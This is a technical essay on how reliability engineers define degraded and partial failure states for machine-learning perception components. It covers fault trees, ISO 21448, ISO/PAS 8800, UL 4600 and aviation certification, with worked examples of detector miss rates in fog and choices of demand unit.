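# Defining degraded and partial failure states for machine-learning components

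## What failure means when a model's performance varies continuously

Reliability engineers estimate how often a system will fail and with what consequences. Their usual models divide the system into components, give each component a few possible states, such as nominal, degraded or failed, and assign a probability to each state. This works well for a valve or a relay. Engineers now also have to account for machine-learning components, such as a pedestrian detector in a car or a sign reader in an aircraft. Each consists of a trained model and its pre- and post-processing, which the rest of the system treats as one part. Such a component has no predefined states. Its error rate varies with its inputs, so engineers who include it in a risk model must decide where one state ends and the next begins.

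### Fault trees and event trees

Bell Laboratories introduced the fault tree in 1962, and Boeing then turned it into a working tool for aerospace, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026). The analyst picks one undesired occurrence, the top event, then works backwards through its causes and joins them with gates. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives examples of the two main kinds. In its AND gate example, a power line goes dead only if two fuel cells and a battery all fail. In its OR gate example, a valve may be closed because of a hardware failure, a test or a human error. The tree ends in basic events, the causes that the analyst does not break down further.

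An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. It branches at each safeguard, first on whether the detector responds and then on whether the emergency brake works. Each path ends in an outcome, and each branch has a probability that depends on the events before it. Analysts often get these probabilities from fault trees.

Every basic event therefore needs a failure probability, and *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) states that the calculation requires these probabilities to be known precisely. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of independent events. An OR gate roughly adds them when they are below about 0.1.

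A failure probability is useful only if everyone knows what counts as a failure. A basic event either happens or does not, and Stamatelatos and colleagues ask that its description specify both what the undesirable condition is and when it occurs. They write that partial failures, such as a valve that opens only partway, are hard to model "because of their continuous possibilities", a problem that long predates machine learning.

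*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) works through a hardware example, a safety function with three sensors, a logic solver, a relay and two valves. Each sensor has a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and is tested every four years. Because a failure can stay hidden until the next test, the probability that a sensor has failed at a random moment is about half the failure rate times the test interval, or 0.0009. The valves have a failure rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and are tested every year, which gives about 0.0066. Both calculations assume a constant failure rate, which according to the NASA handbook requires that there be no wear and no early defects left over from manufacture.

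The handbook gives some basic events a probability per demand rather than per unit of time. Examples are a relief valve failing to lift at the pressure that should open it, or an operator making a slip. A demand is one occasion on which the component must give an acceptable output. Learned components mostly belong in this group.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. A fault, such as a mistake in a program, can lie dormant until some input activates it. An active fault produces an error, which is a wrong value in the internal state. If the error reaches the output and makes the service incorrect, the component has failed. Failure is an event, and the period of incorrect service that follows is an outage. In a pedestrian detector, the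 fault might be a weak learned response to pale clothing against a pale wall. The error would be a low internal score, and the failure would be leaving that pedestrian off the list the detector sends to the vehicle's planner.

Other authors use a different order. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, follow a reliability textbook by Rausand in which the failure comes first and the fault is the failed state that results. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adopts an ISO definition of a fault as the manifestation of an error. Two teams can therefore easily use "fault" to mean different things in the same hazard log. There is much wider agreement that a failure is an event.

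Classical theory recognises conditions between working and broken. Avižienis and colleagues say that a system that loses some of its several functions has suffered a partial failure and now runs in a degraded mode, such as slow, limited or emergency service. Their definition relies on a specification that lists the functions and the modes. A detector that used to find 99% of pedestrians and now finds 93% has not lost any listed function, so it falls outside this definition. For learned components, it helps to distinguish partial failures from degraded states. A partial failure is a single output that meets some of its requirements and misses others, such as a box drawn around the right pedestrian but half a metre off. A degraded state lasts over several demands, with performance below nominal but still above the limit for failure.

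Working systems already sort continuous performance into classes. Orf, Ochs and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems*, map the health of every part of a driverless shuttle to OK, WARNING or ERROR, plus two labels for parts that are irrelevant or unknown. They do this to make very different parts comparable, which is a good reason. But they also describe WARNING as a possible "pre-failure state", an idea that comes from hardware such as bearings, which get noisy before they seize, whereas a detector can miss a pedestrian in perfect weather with no warning stage.

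### Where a fixed model's failure probability comes from

A valve that opened yesterday may stick today. A trained network that no longer learns cannot change in this way. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that such a model is deterministic: an identical input always produces an identical response. Each input is therefore one that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The probability has to come from somewhere else, and Pai takes it from the inputs:

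Pr(fail) = Σ over inputs x of 1[wrong on x] × Pr(x)

The bracket equals 1 if the model's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Pr(x) is the long-run share of x among the inputs the model receives in use. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. Sitorus and colleagues use the same form for a ship's failure probability, averaging a 0-or-1 failure indicator over a model of the disturbances the ship may meet.

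Training determines the first factor, and the place of use determines the second. The operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in use. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the designers intend the system to function, for example paved roads by day in any weather except snow. The ODD determines which inputs belong in the sum, and the operational profile determines their weights. Two fleets can run the same model within the same ODD and still have different failure probabilities, for example because one drives along a coast where fog is more common.

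Khlaaf objects to using fault trees here because the method was developed for hardware that fails at random. Khlaaf argues that software and AI systems fail systematically, and that measuring their failures as if they were random does little to uncover the design problems behind them. Aviation engineers similarly set numerical safety objectives for hardware, but for software they prescribe a rigorous development process and give no failure probability. Pai knowingly departs from this. Pai's fault tree for a system that alerts pilots to No Entry signs on the airfield omits logic errors in the conventional software but includes the learned sign detector as a basic event representing insufficient performance, with a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Road-vehicle engineers use a related term, performance insufficiency.

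Pai argues that images reach the model at random, so over many images a systematic flaw looks just like a random failure. This justifies using a miss rate, provided someone knows the operational profile. It does not answer the other half of Khlaaf's objection, because a miss rate of 0.1 does not show which images cause the misses or why.

Nuclear engineers were debating how to define failure in conventional software twenty years ago. In *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience*, Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues (2006) describe a software failure as occurring when an "error-forcing context", a particular state of the plant, gives the program an input that triggers a dormant fault. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) developed a test method organised by such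 contexts, but acknowledged that the field had no consensus method for quantifying the reliability of digital systems. Learned components are easier to assess in one respect, because a perception model usually makes enough mistakes for testers to count, whereas protection software should fail so rarely that they may never see a failure.

Khlaaf also describes machine-learning models as non-deterministic. This is true of a language model that samples its words from a distribution, but not of a frozen detector. The formula still works for such a language model if the 0 or 1 for each input becomes the probability that the model answers it wrongly.

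### A detector drives into fog

When a car drives from a clear road into fog, its camera-based pedestrian detector may begin to miss people. A risk analyst would naturally describe the detector as degraded and record that state in the risk model.

Yet nothing in the network has changed. An engineer who fed it a clear-weather image at that moment would get the same good answer as an hour earlier. Replaying the recording of the drive would reproduce the same misses on the same frames. When the car comes out on the far side, performance returns without any repair, so the "repair time" is simply the time it takes to cross the fog. A single frame does not even have an error rate, because the answer to it is right or wrong. The rate belongs to a group of frames. For a model without memory, then, a "state" is a property of the stretch of inputs it is receiving. (The whole component may have real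 states of its own: a dirty lens is one, and a tracker that carries information from frame to frame has memory.)

There is also no natural edge to this state. As visibility shrinks from 300 metres to 50, the miss rate climbs gradually, and the analyst has to draw the line. Once the lines exist, grouping the inputs in Pai's sum by state gives the formula on which any such risk model rests:

Pr(fail) = Σ over states s of (share of demands in s) × (failure probability in s)

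Invented but plausible numbers show how it behaves. Let a demand be one encounter with a pedestrian.

| State | Share of demands | Failure probability in the state | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97% | 0.001 | 0.00097 |
| Thin fog | 2.5% | 0.04 | 0.00100 |
| Dense fog | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.00200 |
| All | 100% | | 0.00397 |

Half of all failures come from 0.5% of demands. Merging the two fog rows into a single state, with a share of 3% and an average failure probability of 0.1, leaves the total failure probability at 0.00397. The formula only rearranges the original sum, so the total stays the same however the inputs are divided, as long as the operational profile doesn't change.

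The merged model can become inaccurate when the profile changes. On another route, fog may again make up 3% of demands but divide evenly between thin and dense. The merged model still gives 0.00397, but the true figure is 0.00757, nearly twice as high. This happens because the failure probability for a state is an average over the inputs it contains, so it depends on their mix.

With redundant detectors, the choice of states matters even on the original route. Suppose a second detector with the same failure probabilities backs up the first, and their misses are independent within each row of the table. Squaring the overall average of 0.00397 gives an estimate that both will miss about 1.6 encounters in 100,000. Using two states, clear and fog, gives 30 in 100,000. Using all three gives 84, more than fifty times the first estimate, because both detectors are much more likely to miss in dense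 fog. Probabilities as large as 0.4 also make simple addition inaccurate for OR gates. For two independent events with that probability, the sum is 0.8, but the probability that at least one occurs is 0.64.

The analyst has to make several choices before calculating any of these numbers. The first is the unit of demand. A miss rate per video frame and a miss rate per pedestrian are different quantities, and converting between them requires assumptions about how misses cluster. The second is the limit of acceptability, such as whether a bounding box half a metre off counts as a failure. Avižienis and colleagues warned that failures "can be subjective and disputable" even for conventional systems, and a learned model often has only a set of labelled examples, with no written specification to settle the dispute.

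The analyst also needs a signal that shows which state applies, such as a visibility sensor, a weather report or the model's own confidence score. If the confidence score is the signal, a detector whose score stays high in fog would be classed as nominal. During the drive, a fail-degraded or fail-operational design, which maintains reduced or full service after a fault, can react only to what it detects. The analyst must also divide the conditions into classes narrow enough that the failure probability is steady within each, but broad enough that each contains sufficient test data. The figures need a period of validity, because shares of fog counted over a summer of driving will be wrong by November, and a retrained model needs new failure probabilities in every row.

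## How road and aviation standards define insufficient performance

The road and aviation safety standards described here contain many terms for insufficient performance, but none sets an error rate at which a learned component becomes insufficient. Car makers work mainly with three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but still cause hazards because they do not perceive or decide well enough. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI. UL 4600, a US standard, requires a reasoned case that a self-driving vehicle is safe. Aircraft engineers use an older scheme that limits how often each kind of consequence may occur.

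### From triggering condition to hazardous behaviour

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers functions that depend on knowing what is around the vehicle, from emergency braking to full automation. It describes a chain of causes. One example is a car on a highway whose automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead.

The triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the mistake, perhaps the position of the sign on a bend. It activates a functional insufficiency, in this case the low accuracy of the perception algorithm. This causes an output insufficiency, in which the component reports a vehicle where there is none. The car then brakes for no reason, which is the hazardous behaviour. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the rest of the scenario, such as whether a lorry is close behind and its driver reacts too late.

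This closely resembles the sequence of fault, error and failure that Avižienis and colleagues set out for computers in general. A functional insufficiency corresponds to a dormant fault, an output insufficiency to a component failure, and hazardous behaviour to a failure of the whole vehicle.

ISO recognises two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the stated requirements, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability contributing to a hazardous behaviour" when one or more triggering conditions activate it. The definition also covers limitations that prevent a system from detecting foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives an obstacle detector's inadequate detection rate as an example of a performance insufficiency,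 and a missed object as an example of the resulting output error, or output insufficiency. The performance insufficiency is therefore a lasting property of the component, while the output insufficiency occurs on a particular occasion.

A limitation counts as a performance insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour, which depends on the vehicle around it. For example, a detector might recognise pedestrians up to 60 metres away. With a one-second delay and firm braking at 6 m/s², a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h stops in about 8 metres, so the limited range does no harm. A car at 100 km/h needs about 92 metres, so the detector has a performance insufficiency in the car but not in the shuttle, even though its test results are the same. Until an analyst has established the link to a hazard, ISO calls the limitation a "potential" functional insufficiency.

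According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), a wrong model output becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate for it well enough. A tracker that fills in one missed frame can therefore prevent such a failure.

A test report alone cannot establish a performance insufficiency. Whether a 93% detection rate is sufficient depends on what the vehicle does when it misses the other 7%. ISO 21448's definition sets no numerical limit, grades or minimum duration. ISO notes that several conditions can build up gradually before they trigger anything, which fits a car driving into fog, but it does not divide that build-up into stages. ISO 26262's vocabulary, which also applies in ISO 21448, defines degradation as a state of reduced functionality or performance, again without a numerical limit.

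Numerical limits apply at the vehicle level. An acceptance criterion states how much risk is tolerable, and a validation target is a test result that supports the claim that the vehicle meets that criterion. ISO's examples are one accident per X km for the criterion and no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of Y hours for the target. Developers have to set X and Y for their own market and use.

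For a fault tree, the most useful terms in ISO 21448 are single-point and multiple-point functional insufficiency. A single-point insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour by itself, so it sits under an OR gate. A multiple-point insufficiency does so only in combination with insufficiencies in other elements, so it sits under an AND gate. ISO describes a driving assistant that steers wrongly under one triggering condition, while the camera that should notice an inattentive driver fails under another. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver. The analyst must still check whether the conditions are independent, since a low sun might dazzle both the driver-monitoring camera and the camera used for steering.

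Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that ISO 21448 lacks a concept for sequences of errors. If a detector misses a stopped car in one frame, braking may be delayed for an instant, and the vehicle can compensate by braking harder. If the misses continue, the vehicle runs out of room to stop. They therefore propose the "hazardous error pattern", which could be defined by a limit on the total time the detector fails to detect an obstacle during an approach. They work backwards from the vehicle's behaviour to the broadest set of error sequences that would still cause a collision, and enter these patterns as events in a fault tree. The physics of braking then determines the limit, which is a much better basis than a round percentage, but this requires a model of the vehicle and of each scenario.

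### Insufficiencies and faults

ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, meaning design mistakes that every copy of a product shares. It separates the two because ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and covers only departures from it, and because insufficiencies need different measures. For example, when a detector misses people in fog even though no part is broken, engineers can add a radar, retrain the model on foggy images or restrict the function to clear weather.

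*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first reason with potholes. If no written requirement exists for the vehicle to slow for bad road surfaces, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and an analysis under ISO 26262 will not consider it.

The separation can give the same component two different ratings. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), exposure, or how often the situation arises (E1 to E4), and controllability, or how easily people can avert the harm (C0 to C3). Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or the label QM (quality management), which brings no special safety requirements. An ASIL reflects how much care a hazard requires, not how well a component performs. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware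 failures, below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D, but none for mistakes in software.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) applies ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The hazard is that the feature switches on because perception wrongly judges a road suitable. The ISO 26262 analysis rates this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible. The ISO 21448 analysis rates it S2 and C2, and that standard requires further investigation of anything above S0 and C0. In ISO 26262's table, S2 with C2 leads to QM only when exposure is in one of the two lowest classes. A rare hazard can therefore be rated QM under ISO 26262 and still need investigation under ISO 21448, and a team that skips QM components would overlook it.

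Abbaspour and colleagues also describe how to derive test targets from a tolerable risk for the vehicle. Developers start from a principle, for instance that the function must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. They trace each hazard down a tree of causes, then set a target for each class of scenario in which a cause can occur. The structure is sensible, but in the worked example Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion and go on to the remedy, so they never show how to calculate a limit for the perception component.

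Werling and colleagues, who describe the safety framework behind BMW's first system for driving with eyes off the road, think the main weakness of ISO 21448 is its guidance on breaking a vehicle-level criterion down into component performance. The standard suggests doing this, they write, "but stays vague on how to accomplish that". They see less of a problem with driver assistance, where an attentive driver can correct most errors. Engineers may then accept, for example, one failure to keep the lane every 1,000 hours, and about 3,000 hours of road testing without a failure would support that rate with 95% confidence. Once the driver may look away, the tolerable rate is so low that a large fleet would need many years to confirm it through road tests alone.

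Their alternative is to measure the components and calculate the rest. In a simplified example, three sensors watch for pedestrians and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. Over 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, the authors put the miss probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The system fails when at least two sensors miss, which for independent misses has a probability of

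p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure. Testing the sensors individually reduces this by a factor of 100, provided their failures are independent. The authors assume this for a first analysis because the sensors are a camera, a lidar and a radar. If the second sensor's only miss had occurred in the same encounter as one of the third sensor's misses, the car would have failed once in 1,000 encounters, roughly ninety times the calculated rate. The example still provides a formula for how good each component has to be, which ISO 21448 does not.

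Werling and colleagues also object that using two frameworks with separate vocabularies creates extra work, and that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to resolve every error they identify. No perception system can achieve this, because a requirement such as locating every pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of one metre will always fail in some test. These arguments suggest that a risk model needs to include both insufficiencies and faults in a single calculation, since a pedestrian may go undetected because of fog, a dead camera or a mixture of causes. They do not show that insufficiencies and faults are the same thing.

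The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still in force. ISO marked it for revision on 14 October 2025 and opened a study of a working draft on 3 July 2026. The scope listed for the draft has the same wording as before, so the distinction between insufficiencies and faults seems likely to remain.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* tailors ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI elements of a vehicle. It also applies where ISO 21448 does not, for example to an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO published the document in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard.

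The central term in ISO 8800 is the AI error. Mickle and Nelson (2025), in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, cite its definition of AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from "AI errors caused by faults and functional insufficiencies". A corrupted memory cell and a poorly learned response to fog can both cause an AI error. The two older standards handle these causes separately, but ISO 8800 brings them together at the output of the AI element. This is convenient for a risk analyst who only needs to know whether the system detected a pedestrian. Mickle and Nelson trace an AI model's functional insufficiencies to its data, design, and requirements.

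According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a pre-processing step that contains no AI stays under ISO 26262 even if it is part of an AI system. Different parts of one machine-learning component can therefore fall under different documents, and the component's failure probability has to cover all of its parts.

ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on limiting output insufficiencies and another on metrics, measurements and the design of thresholds, but it leaves the values open. ISO explains that AI's uses are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk, so each project has to make its own argument that its risk is low enough. The specification also excludes hazard analysis because ISO treats it as vehicle-level work. Werling and colleagues therefore object again that the specification assumes someone has already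 turned the vehicle's risk criterion into error rates for the AI component.

Developers can write quite specific thresholds. In an example from Mickle and Nelson, the probability that a network misses a nearby pedestrian twice in succession must stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour. Testers would need about three million hours without such an event to support that figure with 95% confidence. The example also sets a qualitative requirement that the evidence cover sufficiently diverse pedestrians. This helps because testers would learn little about children at dusk from a million hours among adults in daylight. But "sufficiently diverse" has no natural limit, so some of the judgement moves from setting the error rate to choosing the test set.

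The most useful provision for defining reliability states requires developers to identify two cases and report them to whoever develops the surrounding system (Hawkins, 2025, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*). In the first, the AI system does not fully conform to its safety requirements. In the second, it fulfils them in only a limited part of the input space, the range of inputs that it should handle. Developers must also document known insufficiencies and the regions of the input space where they occur.

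Such a report is close to what a risk model needs because it gives a region, such as dense fog, and a requirement that the component fails to meet there. However, it does not have to include the share of demands that fall in that region or the probability of failure within it, and an analyst needs both to calculate risk. It also does not distinguish a component that narrowly misses its requirement from one that is useless.

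ISO also marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for a series of full standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions and concepts. *Part 2* will contain general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts will add details for machine learning. The 2024 scope lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, whereas the new scope refers only to "AI errors". Anyone who uses these terms in a risk model should record which edition they come from.

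### The stop-sign use case

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the use case for BSI, the British standards body. In it, a camera on a self-driving car sends images to a learned detector, which draws boxes around traffic signs and labels them. Hawkins begins with the number of stop signs the car may miss and ends with a test in artificial haze.

| Level | Requirement or result |
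|---|---|
| Vehicle | A permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles (no figure given) |
| Single sign | A maximum probability of missing it (no figure given) |
| Video frame | Correct detection in 95% of frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres |
| Test set | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
| Conditions | The same precision across ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage |
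| Test result | Precision of 0.90 held up to a haze level of 0.5 |

A limit on missed signs for the whole vehicle can validly be converted into a limit for each sign. If the car is allowed to miss one sign per 1,000 miles and passes 500 signs in that distance, its probability of missing each sign can be at most 0.002. This limit depends on the route, since a car that passes 1,000 signs in the same distance would have to halve that probability to 0.001.

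The share of frames in which a detector succeeds does not determine how many signs it misses. At a steady 50 km/h, the car covers the last 80 metres in just under six seconds, and a camera taking ten frames per second records about 58 frames. A detector that succeeds in 95% of frames might lose about three frames of every approach and never miss a sign, or it might lose every frame for one sign in twenty. With 500 signs per 1,000 miles, it could therefore miss no signs or 25. Hawkins explains that the system architect must specify how many detected frames each sign needs, but the requirement sets only an overall share. Applying the requirement to each approach separately would rule out losing every frame for a sign.

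Besides meeting the 95% requirement, the component must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position and avoid detecting stop signs that do not exist. The limit for false stop signs is 99% per frame, but its wording is ambiguous. If it means that 99% of frames without a stop sign must be free of false ones, the remaining 1% allows one false detection every ten seconds at ten frames per second. The car could not brake for each of them, so its tracking software would have to filter out nearly all.

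Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one measure, mean average precision. The detector gives every box a confidence score. If the system accepts boxes with lower scores, it finds more of the real signs (higher recall) but usually accepts more false ones too (lower precision). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision is the mean of these areas across the object classes. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box sufficiently. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

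An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee detection in 95% of frames. A detector could find the stop sign in 90% of frames, never raise a false alarm, and miss the sign in the other 10% at every confidence setting. Its average precision would be exactly 0.90, so it would pass, yet it would miss the sign in twice as many frames as the safety requirement allows. Average precision also covers many confidence settings, while the car will run at only one. A direct requirement on recall at that setting would be easier to trace to missed signs.

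Position causes a subtler problem. Hawkins asks developers to show that a box which fails the overlap test also violates the 1.2-metre limit, but safety depends on the reverse, that every sign more than 1.2 metres out of place fails the overlap test. The test catches sideways errors of this size, because a sign 0.75 metres wide that appears 1.2 metres to the side does not overlap its true position at all. Errors in distance can pass, however. Suppose the car judges how far away a sign is from its apparent size, and the box is 5% too small in both directions but otherwise well placed. The overlap is still 0.90, but a sign 80 metres away now seems to be 84 metres away, an error more than three times the limit.

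In the last step, testers used DeepCert to increase the haze in images until the chosen model no longer met its requirement. The model held 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. However, the robustness requirement covers fog from "none" to "high", and the use case has no scale for converting 0.5 into one of those grades or into metres of visibility. Hawkins also wants the detector to perform at least as well in fog as a competent human driver, which the haze test does not assess.

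Above 0.5, then, the duty to report applies, and Hawkins mentions restricting the vehicle to a certain level of fog as the likely remedy. In practice, this makes 0.5 the boundary between the assured and unassured states. The boundary's position depends on the choice of 0.90, and a limit of 0.95 would presumably have put it in thinner haze. The car would also need a way to measure haze on the road to act on the boundary.

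The precision figure cannot be used as a failure probability either. Testers added images from the extremes of each condition, along with combinations that are hard for human drivers. This is good practice for finding weaknesses, but the average no longer reflects how often each condition occurs in use. To estimate missed signs per 1,000 miles, an analyst would have to measure misses separately in each condition and weight them by the operational profile.

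Hawkins presents the use case as a single pass through a process that real projects would repeat many times, so gaps are expected. It still shows that requirements can change a lot between a vehicle-level limit and a model metric, even when each one looks reasonable on its own.

### UL 4600

ISO's documents mostly describe activities and their results. UL 4600, which reached its third edition in 2023, centres on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular vehicle is safe enough. It is also more explicit about neural networks than the older ISO standards. It identifies problems such as non-determinism and vulnerability to manipulated inputs, and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) finds no mention of neural networks in ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, though ISO 21448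 does refer to machine learning in general.

Developers have to argue that perception performance is acceptable, accounting for missed objects, false detections and wrong classifications. They also have to cover degraded modes, such as driving on with a failed sensor, and departures from the operational design domain. The standard does not set an acceptable miss rate for any of these.

Its main tool for defining limits is the safety performance indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. For example, a developer might claim that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 and monitor the rate in the field. If the rate rises to two in 1,000, the claim is false, even if nobody has been harmed, and the developer has to revisit the safety argument. The threshold therefore clearly separates evidence that supports the claim from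 evidence that contradicts it. However, the indicator measures a fleet's performance over months, so it cannot show whether a particular car's detector is currently degraded.

### Failure conditions in aviation

In the certification of large aeroplanes, engineers first sort failure conditions by the severity of their consequences. A failure condition affects the aircraft or the people on board, and one or more failures or errors contribute to it. The guidance to the certification rules limits the average probability of failure conditions per flight hour.

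| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

A fifth class, for conditions with no effect on safety, has no limit. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition.

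Engineers usually consider several ways a function can go wrong, such as total loss, partial loss and misleading output, and these can belong in different classes. If a sign reader goes blank, the pilots know they must look for themselves, but if it reports a clear taxiway where there is a No Entry sign, they may rely on that report. Aviation therefore grades a partial failure by its effect on the aircraft, regardless of the component's error rate.

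The probabilities apply to hardware failures and their combinations. For software, engineers follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the US body RTCA. Software is assigned a level based on the most severe failure condition it can contribute to, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect. The level determines how much checking is required, with 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. The level does not imply a failure rate, and safety analysts may not use it as one. DO-178C also gives no credit for statistical models of software reliability, on the grounds that they do not provide enough confidence at the levels aviation needs.

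The amount of testing required supports this position. To show with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. The guidance also distinguishes errors from failures. An error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation that may cause a failure, and the remedy is to find and remove it. Pai's failure budget for the airfield sign detector departs from this practice.

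A learned model fits neither category well. Its misses are too frequent and too regular to ignore, but developers cannot remove them one by one or trace each weight to a requirement, as DO-178C expects for code. A moderate error rate can still be compatible with aviation's very low limits. Suppose a wrong answer could lead to a hazardous condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and the model makes one decision in a one-hour flight. If it is wrong once in 1,000 times, the remaining safeguards must catch all but one in 10,000 of its errors. The model's acceptable performance therefore depends on those safeguards, as it does under ISO 21448.

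The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that work in a team with them. Applicants should define the operational design domain of the learned part, choose performance metrics, and provide quantitative bounds on how far performance on test data carries over to new data. This "learning assurance" supplements conventional development assurance. EASA does not set one accuracy threshold for every model, because the requirement comes from each system's safety assessment. In November 2025, the agency published a non-binding proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, for public comment.

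The industry's counterpart is ARP6983/ED-324, a joint SAE and EUROCAE process standard that was still in draft in 2025. It concentrates on models that developers train in advance and then freeze, and it sets out a development process for them from requirements and data through to verification. Because such a model is frozen, a measured error rate at least describes a model that stays the same. Neither EASA's approach nor the draft standard converts that rate into a development assurance level, so an analyst who uses it in a fault tree still has to justify the number separately.

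### The terms compared

| Term | What it applies to | Graded? | Does it carry a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failure (ISO 26262) | Electronic hardware | Targets vary with the ASIL | Yes, per hour |
| Performance insufficiency (ISO 21448) | A vehicle or one of its elements | No | No |
| Triggering condition (ISO 21448) | A scenario | No, though conditions may build up gradually | No |
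| Output insufficiency (ISO 21448) | The output of an element | No | No |
| Acceptance criterion (ISO 21448) | The risk from the vehicle's behaviour | Depends on the criterion | Optional; the developer sets it |
| AI error (ISO/PAS 8800) | An AI element | By its effect on safety | Only if the developer sets a threshold |
| Requirement met in part of the input space (ISO/PAS 8800) | An AI system in a stated region of inputs | Met or not met in each region | The requirement may contain one |
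| Safety performance indicator (UL 4600) | A claim in the safety case | Above or below the threshold | Yes; the developer sets it |
| Failure condition (aviation) | The aircraft and the people on board | Five classes of severity | Yes, per flight hour, for four of the classes |
| Software level (DO-178C) | Software | A to E | No failure probability |

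## Choosing the unit of demand: frame, object or encounter

A failure probability per demand means little without a definition of a demand. For a relief valve the definition is easy, because each rise in pressure that should open the valve is one demand. A pedestrian detector's camera may deliver ten images a second, and the same pedestrian may appear in fifty of them. An analyst can count the detector's failures per frame, per object, per encounter or per hour, and the results can differ by several orders of magnitude.

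*AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) compared detectors that look for other aircraft in video recorded in flight. The detectors found 33% to 48% of the aircraft in individual images but detected 89% to 96% of encounters, because an approaching aircraft usually stays in view for many images. False alarms ranged from 0.0018 to 0.099 per image, which at ten images a second is 65 to more than 3,500 an hour.

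### Converting between units

A frame is one image or one lidar scan. An object is one physical thing, such as a particular sign, and an encounter is one occasion on which the vehicle has to respond to it. Suppose an airport has 20 No Entry signs and a model always misses one because the paint has faded. The model fails on 5% of objects. If that sign stands on a busy taxiway and accounts for 30% of all approaches to signs, the model fails in 30% of encounters, and risk depends on this second figure.

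One encounter can also involve several objects. If three pedestrians cross together and the detector misses each with probability 0.01, independently of the others, it misses at least one in about 3% of such encounters and all three in one encounter in a million. Which figure matters depends on whether braking for one pedestrian also protects the other two.

Getting from frames to encounters takes two pieces of information: how many missed frames it takes to cause a failure, and how misses cluster. Getting from encounters to hours only takes a multiplication:

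rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of triggering encounters × probability of failure per encounter

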